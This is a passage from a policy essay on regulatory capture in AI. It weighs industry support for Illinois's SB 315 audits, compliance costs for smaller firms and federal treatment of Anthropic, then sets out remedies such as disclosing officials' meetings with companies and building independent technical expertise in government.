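In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, the bill that introduced yearly audits. Three technology trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) opposed it, saying that audits were premature without certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. Legislators passed the bill "overwhelmingly", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

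Stigler's theory can explain this, unlike a simple theory in which the industry opposes all regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so the law costs them less than it costs a large rival that does neither. In 2024, a current or former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that companies might want to write their existing practices into law and force competitors to match them.

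There are other explanations. The two companies may have thought audits were a good idea. They may also have wanted to prevent something worse, since a mild law in three large states makes a stricter one elsewhere less likely. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis of a national standard. Both companies knew that the audit would check them mainly against promises they had written themselves.

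But even if industry influence produced SB 315, it is hard to argue that the law moved policy away from the public interest. Illinois had no frontier law before, and it now has the strictest of the three.

### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economic argument behind this is sound, because many compliance costs are fixed and so take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a framework, an audit and lawyers cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion.

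The state laws reduce this effect by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the expensive requirements. For a company just above that threshold, $10 million is still a smaller burden than the cost of training a frontier model. An incumbent whose main aim was to get rid of start-ups would probably not choose these laws.

Some other policies would protect incumbents much more. Requiring a license to train models would let today's developers keep working while newcomers waited for permission. Strict limits on open weights would remove free competitors to paid models. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, which fits the accusation of capture, but by 2025 he opposed requiring approval before release. OpenAI either gave up a valuable advantage or had decided that a license would mostly restrict OpenAI itself.

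Export controls, one of the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying in the spring of 2026, are the hardest case for its defenders. Limits on selling advanced chips to China may well make the world safer, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Either motive would lead Anthropic to support the controls, so its support doesn't show which one matters more. The controls should be judged by whether they work.

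Accusing regulators of capture can be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on LessWrong, uses its title for cases in which an industry alleges capture to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate complaints are sincere, citing Andreessen Horowitz among others. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a real interest in both keeping the market open to them and keeping their costs down.

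*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes the other side, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Both accusations can be true, even of one company. In Illinois, OpenAI supported both the failed liability shield, which would have reduced its obligations, and SB 315, which added to them. It therefore makes more sense to judge each proposal than to decide whether OpenAI is for or against regulation.

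### What capture would have trouble explaining

Votes and election results suggest that the AI industry does not control legislators. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, although some senators joined the winning side only at the end. Illinois legislators easily passed SB 315 over the objections of three trade groups. The companies' favored candidates also did worse than they would have if the industry had that control. Super PACs turned to elections partly because lobbying hadn't been enough.

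Federal officials have also treated one of the leading developers very harshly, which would be unusual if the company had captured its regulators. In 2026, they tried to drive Anthropic out of military contracting and forced it to take its two best models offline, and the FTC demanded testimony from its executives.

Anthropic's troubles are limited evidence against capture, because an administration can be hostile to one company and close to its competitors. If officials punished Anthropic to please its rivals, that would be capture by the rivals, but nobody has shown that this happened. The warning about Fable did come from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. But Fable had a jailbreak, and Amazon would have had good reason to report a dangerous one. The officials who dislike Anthropic also have their own political reasons for doing so.

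The absence of a federal law proves little about whether AI companies have captured their regulators. Companies that want no rules benefit from every year Congress does nothing, whether or not they caused the delay. Senators who disagreed about which risks to cover and House Democrats who rejected preemption weren't all doing what developers wanted.

On this record, the companies have excellent access to government, disagree with one another and often lose. The best evidence of capture is in details that few voters follow, such as a missing audit clause or a private preview. Stigler would have looked there too, because a company cares a great deal about a clause that most people will never read.

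### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to publish officials' meetings with AI companies. Federal lobbying reports list spending and topics, but not what a company asked a particular official for. Senior European Commission officials have to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, and campaigners used those disclosures to calculate that 77% of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The White House could publish a similar list, along with each draft of a framework and the names of the companies that had seen it. Meetings would be somewhat less candid, and some conversations would move to unrecorded dinners. Security-sensitive details would also need an exemption, which officials could abuse.

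Dependence on companies for information is more expensive to fix. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding. For the executive branch, that mostly means a larger CAISI with a right to see the information developers hold. Congress could also rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice and cost about $20 million a year when legislators abolished it in 1995 to save money. A later Congress could abolish a new office for the same reason.

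Limits on changing jobs would be more painful. A two-year wait between leaving a developer and joining CAISI would have kept out Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department chose as director straight from Anthropic. A similar wait after leaving CAISI would discourage researchers from joining, and they already take a large pay cut to do so. Officials could instead recuse themselves from decisions about a former employer, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a director who did this would miss a good share of the center's most important work.

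The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending. Congress can require disclosure, which would help voters see who is behind a Delaware corporation. Ending unlimited spending would take a new Supreme Court majority or a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both chambers and 38 states. Spending limits would also restrict both Public First and Leading the Future.

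Congress could also fund an office to represent the public. Texas has one that represents insurance customers when the state sets rates and rules. An equivalent for AI could review draft rules, question developers' evidence and sue if officials ignored its objections. It would be small and cheap, but it would need some of the same scarce experts as CAISI, and politicians could weaken it by cutting its budget.

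Finally, legislators can leave officials less to decide. A company can't lobby an agency to soften a 72-hour deadline written into a statute. But the compute thresholds and tests in a frontier AI law go out of date, so somebody needs the power to change them, and companies will lobby whoever has it. Congress could require the agency to publish its evidence for every change and let outsiders challenge it in court. That would make it harder for companies to capture the process, but it would also slow the changes down.
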